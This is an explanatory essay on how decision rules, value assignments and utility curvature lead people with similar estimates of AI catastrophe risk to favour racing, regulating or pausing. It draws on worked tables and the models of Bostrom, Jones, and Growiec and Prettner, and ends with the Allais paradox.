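# Risk attitudes and decision rules in AI policy: why similar probabilities lead to opposite conclusions

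## Probabilities, values and decision rules: the background and a worked case

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when the results are uncertain, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Governments and companies now face this kind of choice about artificial intelligence. More capable AI systems may cure diseases and make people much richer, but they may also bring about a catastrophe, here meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Three policies represent the range of proposals: racing, which means building as fast as possible; regulating, which means building slowly under binding rules; and pausing, which means not building more capable systems for now.

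Public figures who state similar probabilities of catastrophe recommend opposed policies, and a short calculation shows how that can happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that some people regard even a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation as grounds for an indefinite moratorium. In his simplest model, however, a launch at that risk raises life expectancy. Suppose the average person alive today has 40 years left if nobody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), and 1,400 years if somebody builds it and it works, because medicine could then hold everyone's mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If a launch carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which holds for any x below about 97%.

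Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves for later work the view that all possible future generations count too. Critics of his conclusion include Olle Häggström, who in *Full speed ahead* reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. But pointing out that the risk is 10% doesn't refute the model, which allows for that risk and much higher ones. A critic has to dispute another part of the model, and decision theory provides the terms for describing which part.

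### Credence, value and expected utility

A credence is how probable a person thinks something is, as a number from 0 to 1. In a lottery, the organisers fix the odds and a player can look them up, but most choices don't come with known odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a dangerous summit. She may have good weather statistics for the region, but she still has to judge how far she trusts them and whether they apply that day. Credences about AI catastrophe also depend on judgement, but there are no statistics of past AI catastrophes to inform them.

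People can disagree about credences themselves. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) discusses the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but engineers consulted by the physicist Richard Feynman thought the real risk was nearer 1 in 100 launches. More evidence about rockets can settle a dispute like that. What follows is mainly about disputes that would remain even if people agreed on the probabilities.

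A value, or utility, is a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out the standard way to assign these numbers. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives her either Cardiff or Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

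The scale has no natural zero or unit, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes are meaningful. Amsterdam can be 0 and Cardiff 1, or Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, and Bangkok will still lie three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, just as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one person's numbers therefore cannot be compared with another's without further assumptions. Two people may assign identical numbers even though one finds every outcome splendid or terrible and the other finds them all middling.

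A decision rule is a procedure that takes credences and values and returns a choice. The standard rule is expected utility. For each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(option) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the option in that state)

The final step is to choose the option with the highest total. People dispute whether reason requires everyone to follow this rule, but the other rules are defined by how they differ from it.

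The rule does put one constraint on the values. No outcome can be infinitely bad, because it would then dominate the sum however improbable it was. Many people say they would not accept any chance of dying in exchange for $10. Yet the same people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, would cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death. Anyone who uses expected utility on AI policy must likewise give a catastrophe such as extinction a finite value, though it can be as low as they like.

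### The sure-thing principle

Under expected utility, outcomes that are the same whichever option a person chooses should not affect the choice. This is the sure-thing principle. The statistician Leonard Savage (1988) introduced it in *The sure-thing principle*, a passage reprinted from his 1954 book, with the example of a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman finds that he would buy if he knew that the Republican would win, and that he would also buy if he knew that the Democrat would win. So he should buy now, even though he doesn't know who will win. Savage thought that people accept hardly any other principle of choice so readily, but admitted that it seldom decides a case by itself.

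The principle has a condition that is easy to miss, particularly in AI policy. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2016) retells a variant by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman thinks that his purchase would improve the Democrat's chances and that this Democrat would be a disaster for the city. Whoever wins, buying is a good deal once the result is known. Buying beforehand may still be a terrible deal, because it makes the disaster more likely. Jeffrey therefore restricted the principle to cases where the states are independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this is too strict, and requires only that the act not *cause* a change in the state's probability.

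A decision table for AI policy should not have "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" as its columns, because the policy affects which of them happens. In such a table, racing beats pausing if there is no catastrophe, since it brings the benefits of AI soonest, and does no worse if there is one, since everyone loses everything under either policy. Racing would therefore seem to be the right choice however probable catastrophe is, even if racing itself makes catastrophe more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a similar case in which a smoker wonders whether to quit. Her lifespan cannot serve as a state of the world, because smoking changes it, but her body's propensity to react to smoke can, because she has it whether or not she smokes. The columns of a table about AI likewise need to be facts that don't depend on the policy chosen, such as whether AI is safe only if people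 build it slowly.

### The four inputs to a policy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", the rule that combines the other two. For policy, it helps to separate out a fourth component, knowledge of how actions affect the world. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, complains that students of decision theory have written a great deal about utility and rather little about how a chooser knows what an action would bring about. He argues that any criterion of rational choice must include this knowledge.

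A recommendation about AI requires credences about what the world is like, beliefs about what each policy would do in each case, values for the outcomes, and a decision rule. Someone who says "I think the chance of catastrophe is 10%" has given at most part of the credences, and it is often unclear which policy they are assuming.

### The worked case

The following table gives numbers for all four inputs. The numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not estimates. Catastrophe has a value of 0 and the world as it is has a value of 60. The outcome is worth 90 if the benefits of AI arrive slowly and 100 if they arrive soon. Arriving soon is worth more because people keep dying in the meantime, about 170,000 a day by Bostrom's figure.

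| State of the world | Credence | Race | Regulate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is safe whatever people do | 90% | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| 2. AI is safe only if people build it slowly | 6% | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 3. AI is safe only if people do not build it | 3% | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 4. Catastrophe comes whatever people do | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Probability of catastrophe** | | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| **Expected utility** | | 90 | 86.4 | 59.4 |

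States 1 to 3 correspond fairly well to a spectrum of scenarios in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which explains the AI company Anthropic's strategy. In the optimistic scenarios, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate ones, safety takes a substantial scientific effort, whereas the table's intermediate state depends on speed. In the pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should develop very advanced AI. Anthropic adds that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so a good record to date may be weaker evidence than people hope that they are in state 1 rather than state 3. State 4 covers disasters that none of the three policies would prevent, such as one caused by some other technology.

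The states are mutually exclusive, so their credences add. Racing ends in catastrophe in states 2, 3 and 4, which together have a probability of 6 + 3 + 1 = 10%. Regulating avoids the catastrophe in state 2, leaving a 4% risk, and pausing avoids it in states 2 and 3, leaving a 1% risk. The expected utilities are 0.90 × 100 = 90 for racing, 0.96 × 90 = 86.4 for regulating and 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 for pausing, so racing has the highest expected utility.

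The sure-thing principle explains that verdict. Racing and regulating both lead to catastrophe in states 3 and 4, so a comparison of the two can ignore those states. In state 1, which has a probability of 90%, racing scores 10 points more than regulating, which adds 9 points to its expected advantage. In state 2, which has a probability of 6%, racing scores 90 points less, which reduces that advantage by 5.4. Racing therefore comes out 3.6 points ahead. Assigning a much higher or lower value to the outcome in state 4 would not change the ranking of the policies, as long as that outcome was the same under every policy.

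The table is crude in at least one way that favours the two policies that build AI. It gives a pause only the value of the present world, but a pause "for now" might end with people building AI more safely a few years later. Anyone who expects that should give the pause more than 60 in some rows, because their belief about what the policy does is different.

### Changing a value, changing a rule

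If catastrophe is worth −100 instead of 0, and the credences and decision rule stay the same, each policy loses 100 points multiplied by its probability of catastrophe. Race falls by 10 to 80, regulate falls by 4 to 82.4, and pause falls by 1 to 58.4, so regulate has the highest expected value. Two people who use the same rule, hold the same credences in all four states, and expect the same results from every policy can therefore choose different policies because one thinks extinction is worse, relative to everything else, than the other does. Race and regulate tie when catastrophe is worth −60, and pause overtakes regulate only when catastrophe is worse than −900.

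The lottery method gives these numbers a meaning. With catastrophe at 0 and the best outcome at 100, a present world worth 60 is as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of catastrophe. A person with those values would risk the present world for the best outcome at up to a 40% chance of catastrophe. Most readers will probably find that reckless. With catastrophe at −100 the limit is 20%, and at −900 it is 4%. So a reader who objects to the first version of the table has, so far, a reason to change its values but no particular reason to give up expected utility.

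Price puts the same idea as a rule of thumb for safety, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. The staff of both may be equally unsure about a case, but they act differently because different mistakes are worse in each setting. As a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI, Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about 1 in 10 million flights. Someone who followed expected utility and would accept no more than that risk in exchange for the best outcome would have to value catastrophe at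 about −400 million on the table's scale. That valuation is coherent, and it shows how far apart people's values can be even when they all say that extinction would be terrible.

Some of the disagreement comes from whose interests a person counts. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence, concludes that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks.

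People can use different decision rules and still make the same choice, so the choice alone may not reveal which rule they used. Someone who keeps the original values, with catastrophe at 0, but picks the policy with the lowest probability of catastrophe instead of calculating expected utility will choose pause, at 1%. Someone who maximizes expected utility but puts catastrophe at −1,000 will also choose pause, which scores 49.4, compared with 46.4 for regulate and −10 for race.

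A second choice is needed to tell the two people apart. Suppose the benefits of AI turn out to be much greater than either person had thought, so that the two good AI outcomes rise by 100 points each, to 190 and 200. For the person who follows expected utility, "regulate now" scores 142.4 and "pause" still scores 49.4, so she switches. The person who minimises the probability of catastrophe has no reason to switch, because the probabilities have not changed. Arguments about the size of the benefits can persuade the first person but not the second, so it is useful to find out which rule someone follows.

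Disagreement about what a policy does can also look like disagreement about values or rules. Regulate won when catastrophe was scored at −100, but someone using the same score might think regulation would fail in state 2, say because developers would evade the rules and build fast anyway. Regulate then ends in catastrophe 10% of the time, as often as race, and delivers its benefits later when things go well. Its score falls from 82.4 to 71, and race wins again with 80. This person may care as much about extinction as any supporter of regulation. Bostrom similarly thinks the pause could do more harm than good if governments implemented it badly.

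Two people can agree that racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and still disagree about how likely each state is. Suppose someone moves the credences in states 2, 3 and 4 from 6%, 3% and 1% to 1%, 1% and 8%. Racing still carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, but most of the danger now comes from disasters that no policy on the list can prevent, and regulation lowers the risk only to 9%. With catastrophe valued at −100, racing scores 80, regulating 72.9 and pausing 47.2.

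## Diminishing value: how much extinction risk a better future could justify

Most people would rather keep the home they own than toss a coin for two homes or none, because a second home is worth less to them than the first. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. The rate at which extra goods lose value, called utility curvature, differs from person to person. So two people who assign the same probabilities and both maximize expected utility can favour different AI policies.

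### Curvature in the worked case

The numbers in the worked case were utilities, so they already included any curvature. Suppose instead that they measure an amount of something good, such as years of healthy life, and that a person's utility is the square root of that amount. The 100 from racing successfully becomes 10, the 90 from regulating becomes 9.49, and the 60 for the present world becomes 7.75. Catastrophe stays at 0. Racing then has an expected utility of 0.90 × 10 = 9.00, regulating 0.96 × 9.49 = 9.11, and pausing 0.99 × 7.75 = 7.67. Regulating now has the highest expected utility, although the credences, outcomes and decision rule are the same as before.

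The square root belongs to a family of utility functions, U = L^(1−γ), where L is the amount and γ (gamma) measures the curvature. At γ = 0 every extra unit adds the same utility, and at γ = 0.5 utility is the square root. In the worked case, racing has the highest expected utility when γ is below about 0.39, regulating from there to about 0.92, and pausing above that. As γ approaches 1, all outcomes in which people survive have nearly the same utility, so the person cares almost only about surviving and picks the policy with the lowest probability of catastrophe.

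Curvature also changes the cutoff risk, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worthwhile. For the previous section's gamble between the present world and the best outcome, the cutoff was 40% at γ = 0. It falls to 23% at γ = 0.5 and 5% at γ = 0.9. If two people both put the risk at 10%, the one with γ = 0.5 would therefore accept the gamble and the one with γ = 0.9 would reject it.

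### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) worked out what curvature implies when the benefit of AI is higher consumption (the goods and services people use). In his first model, AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g while it runs, with a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off, and if people survive, they keep the consumption level they have reached. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

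Another year of AI therefore brings more consumption but also a chance of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life in terms of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c, with death scored as 0, and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000, so v is about 6. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g. Society should stop when

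v(c) = g / δ

Population size and the length of the future don't appear in this rule because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year at a 1% annual risk of extinction. Then g/δ is 10, and society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. As people get richer, they benefit less from extra money, so a year of life is worth more years of consumption to them and v rises. How fast v rises depends on γ.

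At γ = 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and v rises by the logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. For v to rise by 4, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. At a 1% annual risk, the probability of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%. So people with log utility should accept a 33% chance of extinction in exchange for a 67% chance of being 55 times richer.

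At γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. v reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%, so the AI runs for 4.5 years, with a 4% risk of extinction. At γ = 3, it runs for 2.4 years, with a 2% risk.

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. Since v is already 6, society should never switch the AI on, whichever of these curvatures people have. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but he thinks the range of uncertainty surely includes both. Someone with log utility would therefore need to know the annual risk quite precisely, since doubling it cuts the time they should run the AI from 40 years to none. Someone with γ = 2 has less at stake, because the time only falls from 4.5 years to none.

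The model assumes that consumption stops growing once the AI is off, which favours running the AI. If ordinary growth continued at 2% a year, people would have more to lose from extinction. With log utility and a 2% annual discount on future utility, the stopping rule becomes v(c) = g/δ − 1, where the 1 is the ordinary growth rate divided by the discount rate. The AI would then run for 30 years instead of 40, at a 26% risk of extinction.

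### A single gamble and the ceiling on utility

Jones's second model is closer to the question of whether to build superintelligence at all. The risk comes once, when society adopts AI, and the choice is between adopting it and never doing so. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With AI it grows at 10%, or else it becomes infinite immediately, an extreme case that Jones calls a singularity. The cutoff risk is

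1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Jones also considers what happens if AI improves medicine. In the basic version, 1% of people die each year with or without AI, so life expectancy is 100 years. In the other version, AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The cutoffs are as follows.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
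|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Someone who thinks AI carries a 10% risk of extinction could use this table to support either side without changing that estimate. At γ = 1.01, she should accept the risk for 10% growth alone. At γ = 2, she should refuse it even for infinite consumption, unless she also believes that AI would halve mortality, in which case she should accept it.

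Infinite consumption is worth so little at γ = 2 because utility has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. At γ = 2 the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, so a year at today's consumption (c = 1) has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's level for ever, they should accept an extinction risk of at most 1/7, or 14%, to reach the ceiling. But in Jones's model ordinary growth would take them part of the way there anyway, which halves the gain and lowers the cutoff to 7.1%. At γ = 3 the ceiling is 6.5, and the cutoff falls to 2.6%.

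Utility has no upper limit when γ is 1 or less, so infinite consumption would be infinitely good, and people should accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones calls this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature concentrates on values of γ above 1 for that reason.

The value of longer lives has no ceiling in this model. Jones points out that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are "in the same units", because someone who dies of cancer and someone who dies in an AI catastrophe both lose their remaining years. His planner discounts the future by 1% a year and loses another 1% of people a year to ordinary deaths, so the value of the future shrinks by 2% a year. If AI halves mortality, it shrinks by 1.5% a year, and the future is worth 2/1.5, or 1.33, times as much. That gain alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction. Almost all of the cutoff in the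 mortality columns at γ = 2 and γ = 3 comes from longer lives rather than higher consumption.

So for someone with γ = 2 or more, the prospect of AI making people richer is a weak argument for taking a 10% risk, and the prospect of AI curing diseases is a much stronger one. Her decision should depend less on forecasts of economic growth than on how likely AI is to extend lives, and whether medicine could extend them as much without AI.

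### How much to pay for a lower risk

A cutoff treats the probability of catastrophe as fixed, but people can spend money to lower it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, slides for a talk, compares AI with Covid-19. He estimates that society in effect spent 4% of GDP to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and he thinks the risk from AI is at least that large. He also uses the standard American value of a statistical life, $10 million, which economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger lasts for two decades, that justifies spending about 5% of GDP each year.

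The amount worth spending depends on how much it would reduce extinction risk, which nobody knows. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with γ at 2. In each, he drew the extinction risk at random between 0 and 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove between 0 and 100%, and the other uncertain quantities from similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1%, because in some runs the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. These figures assume that people care only about their own survival. The average rises to 18.4% of GDP if they also place a modest value on future generations, or to 20.7% if they remain selfish but the risk can be as high as 10%.

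Jones's simulations show that a person can take a risk of around 1% seriously without caring about distant generations at all. The results follow from his ranges, which aren't evidence that safety research works, and he lists the effectiveness of this spending as an open question.

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and let extinction happen either at once or years after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. In their preferred cases, with γ above 1, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might decide not to develop AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. If utility has no ceiling, the planner might develop AI despite the risk, but would still pay a great deal to reduce it.

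Growiec and Prettner base their preferred values on the majority of estimates from studies of individuals. They warn, however, that γ measures both how strongly people prefer consumption to stay steady from year to year and how much extinction risk they will accept. It isn't obvious that people who like a steady income are also cautious about extinction. They also think that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision, and that the public behaviour of such people suggests an unusually low aversion to existential risk. The low values of γ in their paper partly represent that situation. If they are right, an AI policy could reflect a value of γ that few members of the public share.

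### Risk aversion about years of life

In Jones's models, people get less and less out of extra consumption, but each extra year of life is worth as much as the last, apart from the discount on the future. Bostrom's simplest model, in the superintelligence paper that opened the previous section, ignores consumption. Its 97% cutoff comes from comparing 1,400 years of life with 40. Even if superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years to only 60, a launch would increase life expectancy at any risk below 33%.

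Most people, though, probably value an extra ten years more if they would otherwise live 30 years than if they would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. To model this, he applies the same kind of curvature to years of life. Health economics studies typically find a γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and he uses 0.26 as his main value.

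His tables give the best time to launch, but the effect is easier to see in the simple choice between launching now and never launching. With utility L^(1−γ), the cutoff is

1 − (40/1,400)^(1−γ)

The highest extinction risk a person would accept is 93% at γ = 0.26, 83% at γ = 0.5, and 30% at γ = 0.9. On these assumptions, a person would reject a 10% risk only if their γ were above about 0.97.

Someone with γ = 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining lifespan, which many readers will find reckless. If she would accept only a 10% chance, her γ is about 0.85, well outside the range that Bostrom takes from the literature, but the formula still gives a 42% cutoff for 1,400 years. So even someone much more cautious about her own life than the studies suggest could accept a large extinction risk, if the 1,400 years are realistic and future years count as much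 as present ones.

The second condition matters a great deal. Bostrom considers people who discount the future, meaning they care less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 present years, and 40 years are worth about 18. He also considers the possibility that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. His assumptions give the following cutoffs for launching now rather than never.

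| Assumptions | Cutoff at γ = 0 | Cutoff at γ = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 93% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 35% |
| The same discount, and life after AI is twice as good | 72% | 61% |

The discount lowers the cutoff far more than the curvature does. All of these cutoffs are still well above 10%, so a person who accepts the rest of the model and thinks the risk is 10% should prefer launching now to never launching.

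Someone might think the model overvalues very long lives. On a view that Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about seventy is bad for a person, but living far beyond that age is not much better than reaching it. He agrees that the best time to launch would then be much later. However, he thinks the view is appealing largely because old age today often brings frailty and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others suppose, but it is little evidence about the value of living past 800.

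Jones's and Bostrom's values of γ are therefore not comparable, and a person can have a γ of 2 for consumption and 0.26 for years of life without contradiction. The models are more alike on longevity than their headline figures suggest. If Jones's planner did not discount the future and AI extended life from 40 years to 1,400, the planner would also accept a risk of up to 97%. Jones's cutoffs are lower mainly because he discounts the future and assumes that AI only doubles life expectancy.

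### Choosing a launch date

Launching now and never launching are not the only options. Bostrom next supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year, and asks how long people should wait. Waiting has a cost because about 1 in 40 people die each year before the launch. It is worthwhile as long as the yearly fall in the risk exceeds the yearly chance of missing out on a launch that would have succeeded. The formula in his appendix puts the best delay, in years, at

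t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives zero or less, people should launch at once.

Suppose that a launch today carries a 50% risk and that safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. The formula gives a delay of about nine years, after which the risk is still 32%. If the risk today is 10%, people should launch immediately unless safety work removes at least a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Discounting the future at 3% a year makes people more patient, because the centuries after a launch count for less. They would then wait about 15 years in the 50% case and launch at a 23% risk. In the 10% case, they would still launch immediately if safety work removes 5% a year.

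A better life after superintelligence is a reason to launch sooner, but only up to a point. Once that life would be good enough, Bostrom explains, the main concern is to reach it at all, and people have to balance the risk of a failed launch against the risk of dying before a launch. If each additional year of life is worth less than the one before, the best delay is longer and launching immediately is worthwhile in fewer cases, but at the values he uses, the best delays are still generally short.

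In many scenarios in Bostrom's more detailed models, people should develop the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system, and then to slow down as they run out of tractable problems. A delay soon after the system is finished therefore improves safety more than an equal delay earlier. The pause also leaves time to learn from safety tests. In the terms of the worked case, this is close to racing at first and regulating later.

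The best launch date also varies from person to person. Old and sick people have less time to wait, and people with a poor quality of life have less to lose and more to gain. Similarly, Jones finds that a year of life is worth fewer years' consumption to a poor person than to a rich one, so poor people have more reason to gamble on growth. On Bostrom's account, a government that gives priority to the worst off would probably want an earlier launch than one that counts everyone's interests equally, so concern for the vulnerable does not always favour caution.

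### Whose lives count

So far the people who stand to gain or lose have mostly been alive today. Bostrom (2003) had considered the question from a wider perspective more than two decades before his paper on timing. If all the people who could ever live count, then what matters most is that humanity survives to fill the universe, and the date at which it starts matters very little. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (One percent of a billion years is 10 million years.)

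In the same article Bostrom noted that this conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, on which extinction is bad only for the people it harms, not because it prevents new people from existing. That view requires balancing safety against speed, because people alive now will benefit only if they live long enough. The 2026 paper works out that balance in detail. The two papers give opposite advice mainly because they count different people, not because Bostrom changed his mind about the probability of catastrophe.

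In the worked case, suppose that a long future worth 10,000 follows every outcome in which humanity survives. Survival is then worth 10,100 under racing, 10,090 under regulating and 10,060 under pausing, instead of 100, 90 and 60. The expected utilities are 9,090 for racing, 9,686 for regulating and 9,959 for pausing. The differences between the surviving outcomes now hardly matter, so the policy with the lowest risk has the highest expected utility, even without curvature.

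That calculation assumes that a pause delays the long future without losing it. Jones's results show how much this assumption matters. He lowered the discount rate to give future generations more weight and assumed that AI brings infinite consumption. At γ = 2 and with no improvement in mortality, the cutoff fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. When AI also halved mortality, the cutoff rose from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer. Part of that increase comes from population growth, since mortality falls while the birth rate stays the same. But in a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

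Jones and Bostrom (2003) answer different questions. Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so refusing it means that all future generations go without its benefits. Bostrom compares adopting it now with adopting it later, so future generations lose almost nothing if we wait. A person who cares about the distant future might therefore accept a large risk if the only alternative were to give up AI for good, but refuse a small one if waiting would make AI safer. Which result applies to a pause depends on whether it is likely to become permanent, a possibility Bostrom now lists as one way a pause could go wrong.

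### Objections to the calculations

Some critics reject the comparison between a good AI future and the present world because it leaves out safer ways of reaching the same future. The worked case supports this objection. With square-root utilities, racing scores 9.00 and pausing 7.67, so someone who considered only those two policies would race, but regulating scores higher than both. A gamble whose risk is below the cutoff is better than refusing it, but another gamble may be better still.

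Bostrom's timing models partly answer this objection, because they compare earlier launches with later and safer ones. They take less account of other ways to extend life. If ordinary medicine greatly reduced mortality, people would lose little by waiting longer for superintelligence. Bostrom models one version of this in which, as soon as the technology is ready, mortality falls to the level that superintelligence would achieve. The best pause is then longer, though not dramatically, at a 3% discount rate, and considerably longer at 1.5% when the initial risk is high. He treats this as a separate scenario and doesn't estimate how likely it is, so his main results give it too little weight for anyone optimistic about medical research without superintelligence.

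Häggström objects that most of Bostrom's analysis concerns people's well-being and leaves out much of what they want for the world after their deaths. He doubts that many ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Expected utility could accommodate the objection about values by lowering the value of extinction. The objection about consent is harder to accommodate because it concerns who may impose a risk on others. Even a gamble with excellent odds for everyone might be wrong to impose on people who have refused it.

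Bostrom has told critics of his person-affecting assumption that he would not endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one component of a sensible moral view, and that governments in practice care much more about existing citizens than about all the people who might ever live. Critics have replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive is happy. They seem right, since governments spend money on storing nuclear waste safely for centuries, which would make little sense if they cared only about people alive today.

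Another objection is that the simple model would justify killing most people to benefit a few. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk in his models can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain deaths monstrous, but for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because the surviving 3% could rebuild.

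Bostrom has replied that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that a launch below that risk would increase life expectancy. He adds that killing a random group of people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to develop is not, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. The lottery would also leave people with very unequal lives, which matters to anyone who values equal outcomes as well as equal chances. These replies weaken the comparison but don't remove the equivalence, which also holds at lower levels of risk in his later models.

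Jones acknowledges that his models have the same feature. His planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of human extinction, because an individual has a 10% chance of dying in either case. He accepts that many people think extinction is worse and that their cutoffs might be lower. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for the instinct that extinction is worse. An individual who dies may leave children, so families can survive many separate deaths, but nothing can make up for everyone dying at once.

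The timing model's results are sensitive to even a little concern for the future. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested considering the case where existing people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a 50% initial risk and 5% yearly safety progress, launching after nine years gives people a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they accept about 10% less, they can launch after about 22 years instead, which lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

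## Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Utility curvature changes how much an outcome is worth to someone, but each outcome still counts in proportion to its probability. Risk weighting gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability, even after the person has decided how bad they are. The best evidence that people weight outcomes this way, and that this differs from curvature, comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

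### The Allais choices

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen presents the choices as a lottery with 100 equally likely tickets. A person chooses between gambles A and B, then separately between C and D.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
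| Gamble C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to choose B over A and C over D. B guarantees a million dollars, and many people would not risk that for a 10% chance of five million. With either C or D they will probably win nothing, so they may as well try for the larger prize.

Both choices seem sensible, but no set of utilities can justify them together under expected utility. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Tickets 1 to 89 pay the same in A and B, so they cancel out, and choosing B requires

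0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

Tickets 1 to 89 also pay the same in C and D. Choosing C therefore requires

0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1)

which is the exact opposite. Curvature can make the second, third and fourth million worth as little as anyone likes, but it cannot make both inequalities true. People who make these choices are violating the sure-thing principle, because they let the prize on tickets 1 to 89 influence them.

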